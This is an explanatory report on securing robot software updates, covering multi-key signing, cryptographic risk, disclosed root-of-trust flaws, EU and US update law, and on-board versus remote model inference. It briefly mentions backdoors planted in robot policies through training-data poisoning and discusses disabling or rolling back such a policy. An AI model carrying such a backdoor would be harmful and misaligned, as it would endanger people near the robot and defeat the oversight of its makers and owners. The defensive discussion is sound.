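TUF and Uptane both let the maker set a threshold, the number of different keys that must sign a file before a robot accepts it. Suppose each key has a 0.01 chance of being stolen during the robot's life, and that thefts are independent.

With one key, an attacker can sign updates 1% of the time. With three keys and a threshold of two, the attacker needs at least two of them. There are three ways to steal exactly two keys and one way to steal all three:

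3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 = 0.000298

The risk falls to about 0.03%, or roughly one thirty-fourth of the risk with a single key.

A higher threshold gives more protection against theft but less against loss, such as a key destroyed in a fire. If robots need all three signatures, the chance that a thief gets every key is one in a million. But if each key also has a 1% chance of being lost, the chance of losing at least one, which would prevent the maker from signing, is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. With a threshold of two, the maker can lose any one key and still use the other two to sign updates and approve a replacement key.

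The figure of 0.03% depends on the thefts being independent. Suppose the maker keeps all three signing devices in one building, and there is a 0.5% chance that an intruder gets into the building and takes all of them. To keep the total risk for each key at 1%, let each also face a separate risk of about 0.5%. The chance of losing at least two keys is then:

0.005 + 0.995 × (3 × 0.005025² × 0.994975 + 0.005025³) ≈ 0.0051

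That is about 0.51%, or 17 times the earlier figure, although each key is as safe as before. Nearly all of the risk comes from the break-in, because it exposes all three keys when they are kept in one room.

Signing keys kept in different buildings can still be compromised together. One administrator may have access to all three devices that hold the keys, or the devices may run the same faulty firmware. If the three keyholders each approve whatever hash the build server shows them, an attacker who controls that server can get a malicious update signed without stealing any keys. The keyholders should therefore get the hash from separate builds. All three keys may also rely on the same mathematics, so one discovery could break them all.

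### Keys that have to last as long as the robot

The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020, but it rose twice in September 2026, according to PostQuantum.com. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September. Both used AI coding agents to adapt existing open-source software for graphics processors. Weis said that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre fleets of these processors.

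A robot's exposure to factoring attacks depends on the length of the RSA key that protects its updates. By the usual formula for the best published factoring method, a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, and a 2048-bit key takes tens of billions of times as much. A robot whose chip accepts only 1024-bit RSA signatures is therefore at risk now, while a 2048-bit key is still far too long for this method to factor.

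The formula does not cover unpublished methods. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses their models had found, and that these posed no immediate threat to the public. *AI models found flaws in internet cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the flaws are in widely used cryptography but do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. Because the details are secret, a robot maker cannot tell whether its own signature scheme is affected.

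Replacing signature schemes is in one way less urgent than replacing encryption. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once the encryption is broken, but can forge signatures only after the signature scheme is broken. A maker could wait if it were able to replace the scheme on every robot, but the robot's first signature check is in read-only memory, which updates can't change.

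Software can solve part of the problem. The program that checks new updates runs under the operating system, so the maker can switch it to a post-quantum signature scheme through an ordinary update signed with the old key. After that, the program will reject updates with forged RSA signatures. The read-only start-up code would still accept a forged signature, but the attacker would first have to write a false bootloader to the robot's disk, either through physical access or after breaking in some other way. The maker has to make this change before RSA is broken, because afterwards a robot cannot distinguish the maker's last RSA-signed update from an attacker's.

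A new robot can ship with a post-quantum signature check in its permanent code. SLH-DSA, one of NIST's standard schemes, depends only on hash functions, so it is a cautious choice for a check that nobody can replace. Its public key is 32 bytes, but its shortest signatures are 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. The extra size is negligible for a 6-gigabyte model but awkward for a motor controller with a few kilobytes of free memory. A robot could also require both kinds of signature, so that an attacker would have to break both schemes.

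Permanent code can also contain mistakes. Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust that chip companies build into their processors, mainly for data centres. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude found a flaw in it, which Antipov identifies as CVE-2026-11835 in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (2026). According to NIST's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), Caliptra's read-only code did not validate the memory address it took new firmware from during an update. An attacker could point it to unprotected memory, let it verify genuine firmware there, and then change that firmware before it loaded. The chip's attestation would still report the hash of the genuine version.

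The attacker would already need control of another processor on the same chip, which helps explain the moderate severity score of 5.6. The developers have fixed the flaw, and Lutra Security's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026) lists version 2.1.2 as unaffected. But the code is read-only, so the new version protects only chips manufactured with it. Chips with version 2.1.0 or 2.1.1 would keep the flaw permanently, although their manufacturers might be able to protect the memory in some other way.

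A second Caliptra flaw was more severe than the first, but a manufacturer can fix it with an update because it was in the runtime firmware, not in read-only code. Lutra Security's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026) reports that this firmware misread the result of a function, so an attacker with high privileges could bypass the check on another processor's firmware. NVIDIA's security researchers found the flaw, which has a severity score of 7.2. Read-only code can't be updated, so the usual advice is to keep it as short as possible.

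AI makes such mistakes easier to find. Both Caliptra flaws are logic bugs, in which a program breaks one of its own rules without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, describes a test in which AI models looked for 21 known logic bugs, given the source code but no hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15, though some of the bugs may have been in the newer models' training data. A chip designer can run such a search before manufacture, when a correction is cheap, and anyone else with the source code can run it afterwards.

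### The maker's key and the owner's robot

None of these checks protects the owner from a hostile or coerced maker, because the maker holds the signing key. Uptane could make a harmful update harder to notice, because the Director can send one robot a version that no other robot receives. A public log of signatures would at least leave a record. A threshold restrains the maker only if outsiders hold enough keys to block a release. With a threshold of two out of three, for instance, the maker could hold one key, an independent test laboratory another and a customers' association the third. The maker could then not release an update alone, but urgent repairs would have to wait for a second signature.

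Repair advocates object that the signature check also locks out the owner and independent repair firms. Once the maker stops supporting the robot, the warehouse cannot install a corrected libframe, even though the library is open source and the fix is free. A maker can also use the check to reject other companies' replacement parts, by refusing to run any motor firmware but its own. The objection has merit. Better cryptography makes the problem worse, because owners have often kept poorly protected devices running by exploiting their security flaws.

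One option is to give the owner a signing key. Many personal computers already let their owners add keys to the list that secure boot accepts. Adding a key to a robot could require pressing a button inside the case, so that nobody could do it over the network. The robot would then accept software signed by either the maker or the owner. A thief who stole the warehouse's key could use it to attack only that warehouse's robots, whereas the maker's key would work on all 2,000.

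Makers object that owners who can install their own software could remove the speed limits or switch off the detection of people, and that the maker might be blamed for an injury. The danger is real, but it does not justify locking the whole robot. The maker can let the owner install software on the main computer and keep the safety controller, which cuts the power when someone comes too close, locked under a separate key. This works only if the safety controller does not depend on the main computer for its limits, which is good design anyway. If the maker goes bankrupt, the safety controller stays locked, so the owner could not fix a flaw in it unless the maker had deposited the controller's key and source code with a third party.

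The owner's key could instead be used to veto updates. Uptane permits more than two repositories and lets the maker specify which of them must approve an image. A third repository at the warehouse could hold back every update until the warehouse's staff had tried it on one robot. This would give the warehouse some protection from a hostile or careless maker, which the right to install its own software does not provide by itself. It would not help with repairs after the maker has gone, because the robot would still need the maker's signature. It would also delay security fixes at sites where nobody approves them promptly.

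Few warehouses could use either kind of key without help. A company with 300 robots and an IT department could manage a veto, but a shop with two robots would probably leave every update unapproved. To install its own repairs, an owner would need the source code, or at least the hardware drivers, as well as a key. The most practical arrangement is probably for the maker to keep sole control while it supplies updates, with a veto for customers who ask for one, and to let owners add their own keys once support ends. The maker has to build in the ability to add keys before the robot leaves the factory, because it cannot sign an update to unlock the robot after it has closed down.

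## Laws that require, regulate or block updates

A maker can build a sound update system and then stop sending updates, because patches keep costing money long after the sale. EU law will soon forbid this for most robots. US law for a time barred some makers from patching equipment they had already sold. Safety laws allow updates but may require a new assessment when an update makes a machine more dangerous.

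### Patches for as long as the robot should last

*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), requires makers of robots placed on the EU market from 11 December 2027 to repair vulnerabilities without delay and supply security updates free of charge. A maker can charge for these updates only if the product is tailor-made and the business customer agrees. A rack-carrying robot sold from a catalogue is not tailor-made.

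Where applicable, security updates must install automatically by default. The annex, as reproduced by Springlex, also requires a "clear and easy-to-use opt-out mechanism" and an option to postpone updates temporarily. According to the law's preamble, the requirement for automatic updates does not cover products whose users would not reasonably expect them, such as those in industrial settings where an update could interrupt work. A robot vacuum should therefore install security updates automatically unless its owner opts out, while a warehouse robot can probably wait for a supervisor's approval. The exception helps warehouses avoid interruptions, but a robot may stay vulnerable if nobody reads the manufacturer's notice.

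Makers must also release security updates separately from new features where technically feasible, so that users can install a patch without accepting a new feature. Version 7.3.1 of the warehouse robot's software combined the libframe fix with new motor firmware. Unless the firmware also fixed a security flaw, the maker should have released the two separately if it could.

The support period, during which the maker has to handle vulnerabilities, must reflect the product's expected working life and last at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Customers who reasonably expect ten years from a warehouse robot should get about ten years of patches. But the maker sets the period, and may consider what competitors offer and how long its suppliers support their core components. The Commission can set a minimum for a product category if market data shows that support periods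 there are too short. When buying the product, the customer must be able to see the month and year in which support ends.

The chair of Uptane's standards committee points out that the support period runs separately for each unit, starting when that unit goes on the market. With ten years of support, a robot sold in January 2028 gets patches until January 2038, and an identical one sold in December 2031 gets them until December 2041. A maker that sells the same design for four years must therefore patch it for nearly fourteen years.

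The maker may patch only the latest version of its software if customers can move to that version without paying for the software or for new hardware. If version 8 needs a faster computer than the older robots have, for example, the maker must keep patching version 7 for them. Each security update must also stay available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later. This lets someone who takes a robot out of storage install the updates it missed, but those updates do not fix flaws found after support has ended.

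Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a maker that is closing down must warn the authorities and, as far as it can, its users. The CRA's list of manufacturers' duties doesn't include handing over source code or signing keys. A warehouse that uses the maker's robot would therefore have time to look for a replacement, but would have no new way to repair the robot it has.

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 treats build pipelines and the servers that distribute security updates as the maker's internal systems, outside the definition of the product. An assessment confined to the robot and its cloud functions could therefore miss a poorly protected build server. The maker still has to distribute updates securely, however, and other EU law covers the network security of many companies.

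### Reporting exploited flaws since September 2026

Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security. Reports go through one online platform to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and, in most cases, to ENISA at the same time.

If the maker establishes at 9 a.m. on a Monday that someone has used the libframe flaw to take over a customer's robot, it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification within 72 hours, by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The fuller notification must describe the flaw in general terms and any steps users can take. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. For a severe incident, that report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. The maker must also inform affected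 users, and if it is slow, the CSIRT may inform them.

The platform opened on schedule. It has no interface for other software, so a company's representative has to log in with a personal account and enter each report by hand on a website, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A new representative can file up to 20 reports before the CSIRT has confirmed that they act for the company. A maker that selects the wrong country's CSIRT may have to file again. ENISA published the list of CSIRTs only on 4 September, a week before the reporting duty began, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA Published the List of Coordinating CSIRTs for All 27 Member States* (2026).

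The deadlines are hard to enforce because they start when the maker becomes aware of the exploitation. The Commission interprets this as the point at which an initial assessment reaches a reasonable degree of certainty. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) explains that the platform does not yet record when this happens for exploited vulnerabilities. An authority that suspects a late report would have to examine the maker's records.

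It is too early to tell whether the reports make products safer. ENISA's first analysis of trends is not due until September 2028. The reporting duty would have done little in most of the robot cases described earlier. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it, and the evidence in those cases came mainly from researchers testing their own machines. The DJI vacuums are a borderline case because Azdoufal received data from other people's homes without meaning any harm, but DJI might still have had to report that as a severe incident. The law also allows voluntary reports of unexploited flaws, but ENISA has postponed this function to a later phase and has not set a date.

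While the law was being negotiated, dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that a store of unpatched flaws would attract spies and criminals. The final text partly addresses this. A CSIRT can delay passing a report to other countries, and in particularly exceptional circumstances ENISA at first receives only general information. Attackers who broke into the platform could still learn a great deal, but some attackers already know the flaws in these mandatory reports.

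### New model weights under the Machinery Regulation

The CRA mainly addresses attacks on a robot's software, while the EU's Machinery Regulation addresses physical injuries the robot could cause. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that the changes to the AI Act's timetable have not delayed it. Robot makers will have to comply with both laws, but for nearly eleven months only the Machinery Regulation will apply in full. If a robot is sold in spring 2027, its safety software must be protected, but the CRA will not yet require the maker to patch it.

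The regulation's rules on "protection against corruption" require the maker to identify the software and data on which safety depends and protect them from accidental and deliberate changes. Connecting another device must not create a hazard. The robot must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely, and it must collect evidence of any change to its software or settings, legitimate or not. A separate rule on control systems requires a log of the safety software versions loaded after the sale. The log must cover the five years after each upload, and national authorities can request it.

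Whoever carries out an update that counts as a "substantial modification" is responsible for a new assessment. The Machinery Regulation and the CRA both use this term but define it differently. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change to a machine already on the market is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. The CRA test is broader. According to Orrick, the Commission asks whether an update changes the product's purpose, significantly alters its cybersecurity risk or affects its compliance with the security requirements.

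The table shows the results of both tests for four updates to the warehouse robot. In the second row, the people detector only helps plan routes, and the separate safety controller stops the robot if someone comes too close.

| Update | CRA | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Label reader with the repaired libframe | Not substantial, since the purpose is the same and the risk is lower | Not substantial, since it creates no new hazard |
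| New weights for the people detector, used only to plan routes | Probably not substantial | Probably not substantial, since the safety controller still stops the robot |
| New weights for the people detector, which may now raise the speed limit when it finds nobody | Depends on whether an attacker could use the detector to make the robot speed up | Substantial if unplanned and if the robot needs new protective devices as a result |
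| Parcel-picking arm with its learned policy | Probably substantial, since the robot has a new purpose | Probably substantial, unless the maker planned and assessed the arm from the start |

The second and third rows differ in what the robot does with the output, and their weight files could be identical. To classify new weights, a maker therefore has to know which other programs use the output and what happens if it is wrong.

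The regulation's main weakness for robots that run learned models is that it exempts planned changes. A maker could write in its original documents that it will retrain the detector every month, then argue that every new set of weights was planned. That would be reasonable if the documents also specified what retraining may change and which tests each new version must pass. Without such limits, a vague plan could exempt almost any change. The exemption matters only for robots already sold, because new robots must comply with the regulation using the weights they ship with.

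Osborne Clarke describes a stricter assessment for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", whose makers will have to document the safety of current and future states. This assessment probably does not cover a detector whose weights change only when the maker sends a new file, since the robot itself learns nothing between updates. The maker can also argue that the assessment applies only to models that perform a safety function, which would exclude the detector in the second row but perhaps not the one in the third.

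The firm that installs the robots takes on the manufacturer's duties if it retrains the detector and the change is substantial. Under the CRA, it need not repeat tests on parts the change does not affect. Orrick adds that substantially modifying a robot sold before December 2027 does not require anyone to bring the whole robot into line with the CRA.

Deciding which tests to repeat is harder for makers of walking robots. According to a guide summarised by Le Fil Robotique, none of the five international standards it examined for humanoids and legged robots had been published. ISO 25785-1, the one most likely to cover a humanoid walking through a factory, had no publication date.

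### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but amendments that year delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under the deal Parliament and the member states reached in May 2026, the Act's requirements do not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission is to add AI safety requirements to the machinery rules. The warehouse robot's people detector will therefore probably fall under machinery law, even if it performs a safety function.

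Other software in the same robot fleet could still be high-risk because of how the warehouse uses it. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers. If the maker's cloud service began to rate packers by how fast they emptied each rack, it would probably be high-risk, even though the robot's movements had not changed.

The CRA's preamble requires the security assessment of a high-risk robot to cover data poisoning, which means corrupting a model through its training data. The backdoors in the FANUC and xArm experiments worked this way. The maker could not exclude the model's weights from the assessment merely because the CRA defines software as computer code.

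### Approving the process for cars

Road vehicles already have rules specifically for software updates. Under UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, a carmaker needs a certificate for its software update management system before it can get a new vehicle type approved. The certificate lasts for up to three years. The approval authority checks whether the company can identify the vehicles an update is meant for, confirm that the update is compatible with their software and hardware, and work out whether it affects any approved function, such as braking.

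If an update affects an approved function, the carmaker may have to return to the authority before releasing it. For other updates, the carmaker records its reasoning and releases them. The vehicle must have enough power to finish the installation, and if the update fails, the vehicle must restore the earlier version or enter a safe state.

This arrangement would suit the libframe repair, because an authority would already have examined the maker's process and the maker could send a small patch the same day. It suits new model weights less well, since a company can follow a careful process and still release a detector that misses people in dark coats. The regulation does not require carmakers to issue updates, so it could complement the CRA's duty to patch but not replace it. The warehouse robot, which never drives on a road, has no equivalent process certificate.

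China examines individual updates as well as the process behind them. Its mandatory standard GB 44496-2024 resembles the UN rules and has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026. Carmakers must also file an update with the industry ministry before sending it out, and they need the ministry's approval to change more advanced automated driving functions. A 2025 notice forbids carmakers from using updates to conceal defects. An update that repairs a safety defect counts as a recall, which the company must report to the market regulator.

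China's system lets officials stop a bad driving model before it reaches the road, but it can also delay repairs to known flaws. None of these vehicle rules covers warehouse robots. If robot makers faced the same rules, monthly retraining of the parcel-picking policy might be impractical. Requiring approval only for models that control movement, and a simple filing for changes such as a patch to an image library, would avoid much of the delay.

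### How US rules came to block security patches

The US prohibition grew out of the rules for radio equipment. An equipment authorization covers a particular device, but the FCC allows the holder to make certain "permissive changes" without applying for a new authorization. A Class I change does not worsen the device's reported radio performance and needs no filing. A Class II change worsens that performance but still meets the minimum requirements, and the holder must submit test results. Software and firmware updates can fall into either class.

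In October 2025 the FCC adopted rules that excluded equipment on the Covered List from these procedures. The law firm Sidley's analysis, *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, concludes that without a waiver, a listed robot could not have received even a Class I security patch. The table shows the order of events.

| Date | FCC action | Updates to devices already authorized |
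|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | New rules take effect; foreign-produced drones and their critical components join the list on 22 December | Barred |
| 21 January 2026 | Waiver for drones and components | Allowed until 1 January 2027 |
| 23 March 2026 | Foreign-produced consumer routers join the list; waiver notice of the same date | Allowed until 1 March 2027 |
| 8 May 2026 | Both waivers extended and widened to some Class II changes | Allowed until at least 1 January 2029 |
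| 28 July 2026 | Foreign-produced robots and power inverters join the list, with a waiver on the same day | Allowed until at least 1 January 2029 |

The ban on patching drones lasted 30 days at most and was probably a side effect of combining two policies. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the FCC's Covered List at first named products and services from particular companies linked to China or Russia. A ban on modifying those companies' equipment affected a limited set of devices. Once the FCC began listing whole categories by place of production, the same ban applied to millions of drones and routers already in use.

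Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* reports that the FCC allowed these updates to avoid immediate security risks to current users and to gain time to consider a permanent framework. By July the FCC had concluded that its concerns about the "continued safe operation" of drones and routers applied equally to robots. The notice allows updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", including patches for vulnerabilities and changes that keep a device compatible with different operating systems (Paganini, 2026, *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*).

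If the warehouse robot was made abroad and received its US authorization in 2025, its maker can send it the repaired libframe. It is less clear whether the maker can send new weights that teach the robot an additional task, because the notice refers to the "continued functionality" of devices and a new skill goes beyond that. The waiver does not cover hardware changes, so the maker could not use it to replace a discontinued Wi-Fi chip with a different one. It also does not cover new robot models, because it applies only to devices with an existing authorization.

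The waiver's end date is the larger difficulty. A robot bought in the US in July 2026 has under two and a half years of assured access to patches, while the CRA will usually require at least five years of patches for a robot sold in the EU from December 2027. The FCC has extended such waivers before and could do so again, but it can also tighten its treatment of existing equipment. A week before it listed robots, it proposed to stop the import and marketing of foreign-produced "military-grade" drones that it had already authorized, according to Pillsbury.

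The original prohibition was also a weak defence against hostile makers, because a company acting for a foreign government would be unlikely to follow FCC procedures before sending a malicious update. It would instead have stopped compliant companies from sending patches that owners needed. However, the waiver does keep open the update channel that worries security officials, and the remaining FCC requirements do little about it. They cover matters such as test results and minimum performance, and do not require anyone to inspect the new code. A better compromise would be to allow patches only if an independent laboratory rebuilds or co-signs them, at least for robots in the most sensitive places.

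### How long to test a patch

A patch for a robot can itself be dangerous. For example, if the repaired label reader used more of the main computer's processing time, the navigation program might respond too late to an obstacle. Testing the patch first reduces that risk but leaves the original flaw unfixed for longer.

Suppose an untested update has a 1% chance of containing a fault that could injure someone, and ten days of tests would catch four in five such faults. Testing then removes 0.8 percentage points of risk. If *r* is the daily chance of an equally harmful attack through the unpatched flaw, waiting ten days adds a risk of about 10*r*. The full ten days of testing is therefore worthwhile if *r* is below 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250. It may be far lower than that for a flaw nobody else has found, and far higher once attackers are exploiting the flaw. The maker should then release the patch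 after a much shorter test.

AI raises the daily chance of attack because it speeds up the search for new flaws and the comparison of software versions to find what a patch fixed. Makers can use the same tools to find flaws before attackers do and to check their patches, but physical tests still take time. If one run of the parcel-picking arm takes two minutes, 300 runs take ten hours on one arm, or one hour on ten arms.

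Faster discovery also means more patches. If each of 50 separate releases had a 1% chance of a dangerous fault, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. It makes sense to combine less urgent repairs and test them together, and to release a patch on its own only when the flaw is serious.

A temporary restriction can often protect the robot while the maker tests an update. For the libframe flaw, the maker could switch off photo uploads from the phone app, which would close the known route to the label reader without changing the robot. Supervisors could also limit the robots to walking pace, or disconnect them if the robots can work without the cloud service. The CRA already requires makers to tell affected users about such measures when attackers are exploiting a flaw.

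Keeping the safety controller separate shortens testing too. If the controller can stop the wheels whatever the main computer does, the maker can release a patch for the label reader after a few hours of automated checks, without fully retesting the emergency stop. The CRA's rule on separating security updates from new features also helps, because a small change leaves less to test.

Makers cannot make such small repairs to model weights. If the maker discovers a backdoor in the parcel-picking policy, retraining may alter every movement of the arm, including those that worked well. The quickest safe response is to disable the arm or return to earlier weights that lack the backdoor. The maker would have to sign the earlier weights again under a new version number, because the robot rejects old versions. The CRA requires makers to repair vulnerabilities "without delay", taking account of the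 risk they pose, so a maker that disabled the arm on the first day could reasonably spend several weeks testing its replacement policy.

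## Running models on the robot or on a remote server

The rules on updates are written for models that reach the robot as files. If the parcel-picking policy runs on the maker's server instead, the maker can replace it between grasps. The robot receives only movement commands, so it has no weights to hash and no version number to compare. Signing and secure boot protect only software that runs on the robot.

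Local inference means running a model on the robot or on a computer at the same site. With an on-site computer, a warehouse can keep its camera images in the building even if its robots are too small to carry a powerful processor. Whether a task should run on the robot, an on-site computer or a distant data centre depends largely on how soon the robot needs the result.

### From motor control to conversation

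| Task | Answer needed within | Where it usually runs |
|---|---|---|
| Motor control | Less than a millisecond | Motor controller |
| Collision avoidance | Tens of milliseconds | Safety controller and main computer |
| Learned movement policy | 100 to 200 milliseconds for each block of movements | The robot or a computer on site |
| Task planning | Seconds | The robot, a computer on site or the cloud |
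| Conversation | About a second | Often the cloud |

The figures for learned policies and planning come from *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and UC Berkeley. The other figures are rough values for machines like the warehouse robot.

Motor control has to stay on the robot, because no wireless network reliably delivers thousands of corrections a second. Collision avoidance should stay there too. Pohland and colleagues sent a small wheeled robot round a corner towards an obstacle that was not on its map. With a good on-board computer, the robot avoided the obstacle every time. With a weaker one, it succeeded in 70% of runs, because updating the map sometimes took up to half a second. The warehouse robot, at its top speed of 2 metres a second, would travel a metre in that time. When the team moved the work to a server and added a network delay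 averaging 10 milliseconds each way, success fell from 100% to 80%.

Makers have more choice about the learned policy, and some now run it on board. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) gives Helix, from the humanoid maker Figure, as an example. Helix divides the work between a large model, which interprets the scene a few times a second, and a small one, which produces movements much more often. In June 2025 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics On-Device, a version of its robot model that needs no network connection. Open models can run on board too. In *vla.cpp*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 on a Jetson AGX Orin, an older robot computer, to control a two-armed research robot. The robot put all the blocks on a table into a box in 18 of 20 attempts.

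### Hiding a 60-millisecond delay

Suppose the parcel-picking arm takes a control step every 20 milliseconds, and a message to the server and back takes 60 milliseconds. If the server returned one movement at a time, the arm would get a new one only every third step, even before counting the model's computing time.

Most VLA models avoid this by predicting a block of movements. If a block holds 50 movements, enough for one second, the exchange can go as follows:

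1. At time zero the arm sends a picture while it carries out the previous block.
2. The new block arrives after 60 milliseconds. Its first three movements were meant for steps that have already passed, so the arm skips them and starts with the fourth.
3. After 500 milliseconds the arm sends another picture. It switches to the resulting block at 560 milliseconds.

The arm moves without pausing, but the last movement before the switch starts 540 milliseconds after the picture it is based on was taken. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 75 centimetres in that time. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models* is one of several recent attempts to deal with this delay.

 

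That 2026 paper points out that an answer from the cloud describes the scene as it was when the camera captured it, and the scene may have changed by the time the robot acts.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of waiting separately from the effect of acting without a new picture. They delayed each block of movements by up to two seconds before it reached a two-armed robot, which stood still while it waited. The robot completed 9 or 10 of 10 tasks at every delay. In simulation, they then varied how many movements a different model carried out before it received another picture. The success rate was 98% with 16 movements, 80% with 32 and 38% with all 50.

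Waiting did little harm because nothing else in the real scenes moved. It would be riskier in an aisle with people, and it slows the robot in any setting. For another arm, which picked up cups, the share of time spent waiting rose from 8% to 73% as the round trip lengthened from 0.11 to 3.65 seconds. *VLA-ULAP* (2026) proposes using a very small model on the robot to predict some of the blocks from new images between calls to a large remote model.

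### Why memory limits an on-board model

A model with 7 billion weights, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, takes up 3.5 gigabytes. That fits easily on NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor, a current robot computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. But the processor has to fetch every weight from memory each time it runs the whole model, and Thor's memory delivers at most 273 gigabytes a second, according to Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*. One pass through the model therefore takes at least:

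3.5 ÷ 273 = 0.0128 seconds

That allows at most 78 passes a second, however fast the processor can calculate. At 16 bits per weight, the same model takes up 14 gigabytes, and the limit falls to about 19 passes a second. NVIDIA's B100, a data-centre processor whose memory delivers 8,000 gigabytes a second, could run nearly 2,300 passes a second with the 4-bit version.

Whether 78 passes a second are enough depends on how the model produces movements. Some models need one pass for each number in a movement. If a movement has seven numbers, the arm gets about 11 movements a second, far short of 50. Other models produce a whole block of movements by running a much smaller network a few times.

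A model's speed depends more on how it generates movements than on its size. Xu and colleagues timed 18 open models on Thor and found that one call took from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds, depending on the model. The number of weights explained only 9% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. The slowest model, VLA-0, has about a fifth more weights than GR00T N1.7 but took 53 times as long, because it outputs its movements as a string of 208 tokens.

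### On-board and remote inference compared

Pohland and colleagues ran the same policy, π0.5, on three computers. Two small arms had to pass a roll of tape from one to the other and put it in a box, with 20 attempts per computer.

| Computer | Time to produce a block | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A100 data-centre processor, over a fast network | About 60 milliseconds | 80% |
| Jetson Thor, on board | 144 milliseconds | 80% |
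| Jetson AGX Orin, on board | 440 milliseconds | 30% |

The remote processor was faster than Thor but no more successful. On Orin, the arms finished each block of movements before the next was ready, so they moved in jerks and dropped or missed the tape. A slower network also seemed to reduce success, which fell from 80% to 70% with a desktop-sized server when the team added the same delay as in the obstacle test. If that comparison also used 20 attempts, the difference is only two.

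Better software has since narrowed the gap. By combining processing steps and storing weights at 4 bits, Xu and colleagues cut the time π0.5 takes on Thor from 318 to 44 milliseconds. That is faster than the A100 in the earlier study, but the newer test used shorter blocks, and similar software would presumably speed up the A100 too. Only two of the 18 models had such software.

Compressing a policy need not make it much worse. In simulation tests by Nguyen and colleagues, two 4-bit versions of GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 190 and 195 of 200 attempts, compared with 196 for the 16-bit original. But Xu and colleagues found that even compiling a model to run faster can reverse a gripper command. A maker should therefore test the version it ships, on the computer that will run it.

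A server in the building is the strongest alternative to on-board inference. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri et al., 2026) found that powerful processors reached over Wi-Fi 7 responded up to about three times as fast as Thor on the robot. With the paper's software, one four-processor server handled 64 robots and eight models while meeting 98% of its deadlines. A few such servers could easily cost less than 300 on-board computers for a warehouse with 300 robots, though a shop with two robots has less to gain.

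Moving the work off the robot also saves power. The Stretch 3, a mobile robot with one arm, has a 216-watt-hour battery, and its sensors and motors draw about 30 watts. With a 6-watt computer that only passes data on, the battery lasts 216 ÷ 36 = 6 hours. With a 60-watt computer that runs the models, it lasts 216 ÷ 90 = 2.4 hours. The saving is proportionally smaller for a robot that carries heavy racks, since its motors use more of the power. Offloading frees processing time as well. In *ORICF*'s test of a mobile robot,

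 published in 2026, the processor load fell from 95% to 16% when a server took over the vision and language models.

The network can become the bottleneck instead. The three cameras in the tape test sent about 100 megabits a second without loss of quality, so ten such robots would fill a gigabit link. Compressing the video to 12 or 6.5 megabits a second made the arms less successful. Using a performance model, Jiang and colleagues estimate that a server is faster than Thor except over poor connections, such as 4G or a link to a distant data centre. They also estimate that splitting one model between robot and server is usually slower than running it all on the robot, because sending the intermediate results takes 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 over 5G.

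Some of these researchers have commercial interests. Most of Pohland's co-authors work at Microsoft, which rents out cloud processors. Jiang and colleagues work at NVIDIA, which sells processors for both robots and data centres.

### The security case for local inference

A robot that runs its own models doesn't have to stream camera images to a server. An attacker who breaks into the maker's cloud then finds fewer images, and a government that can compel the maker to hand over data gets less. The benefit is limited if the robot still sends telemetry for other purposes.

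Local inference also removes one way for an intruder to control the robot. If a remote server produces the arm's movements, an intruder on that server can move every connected arm at once without stealing a signing key. With a local policy, the intruder needs a signed update or some other command channel, which many robots have. Robot vacuums generally navigate with on-board software, yet faulty cloud permissions still exposed the cameras on DJI and Shark vacuums. To get the full security benefit, a maker must also remove or restrict remote commands.

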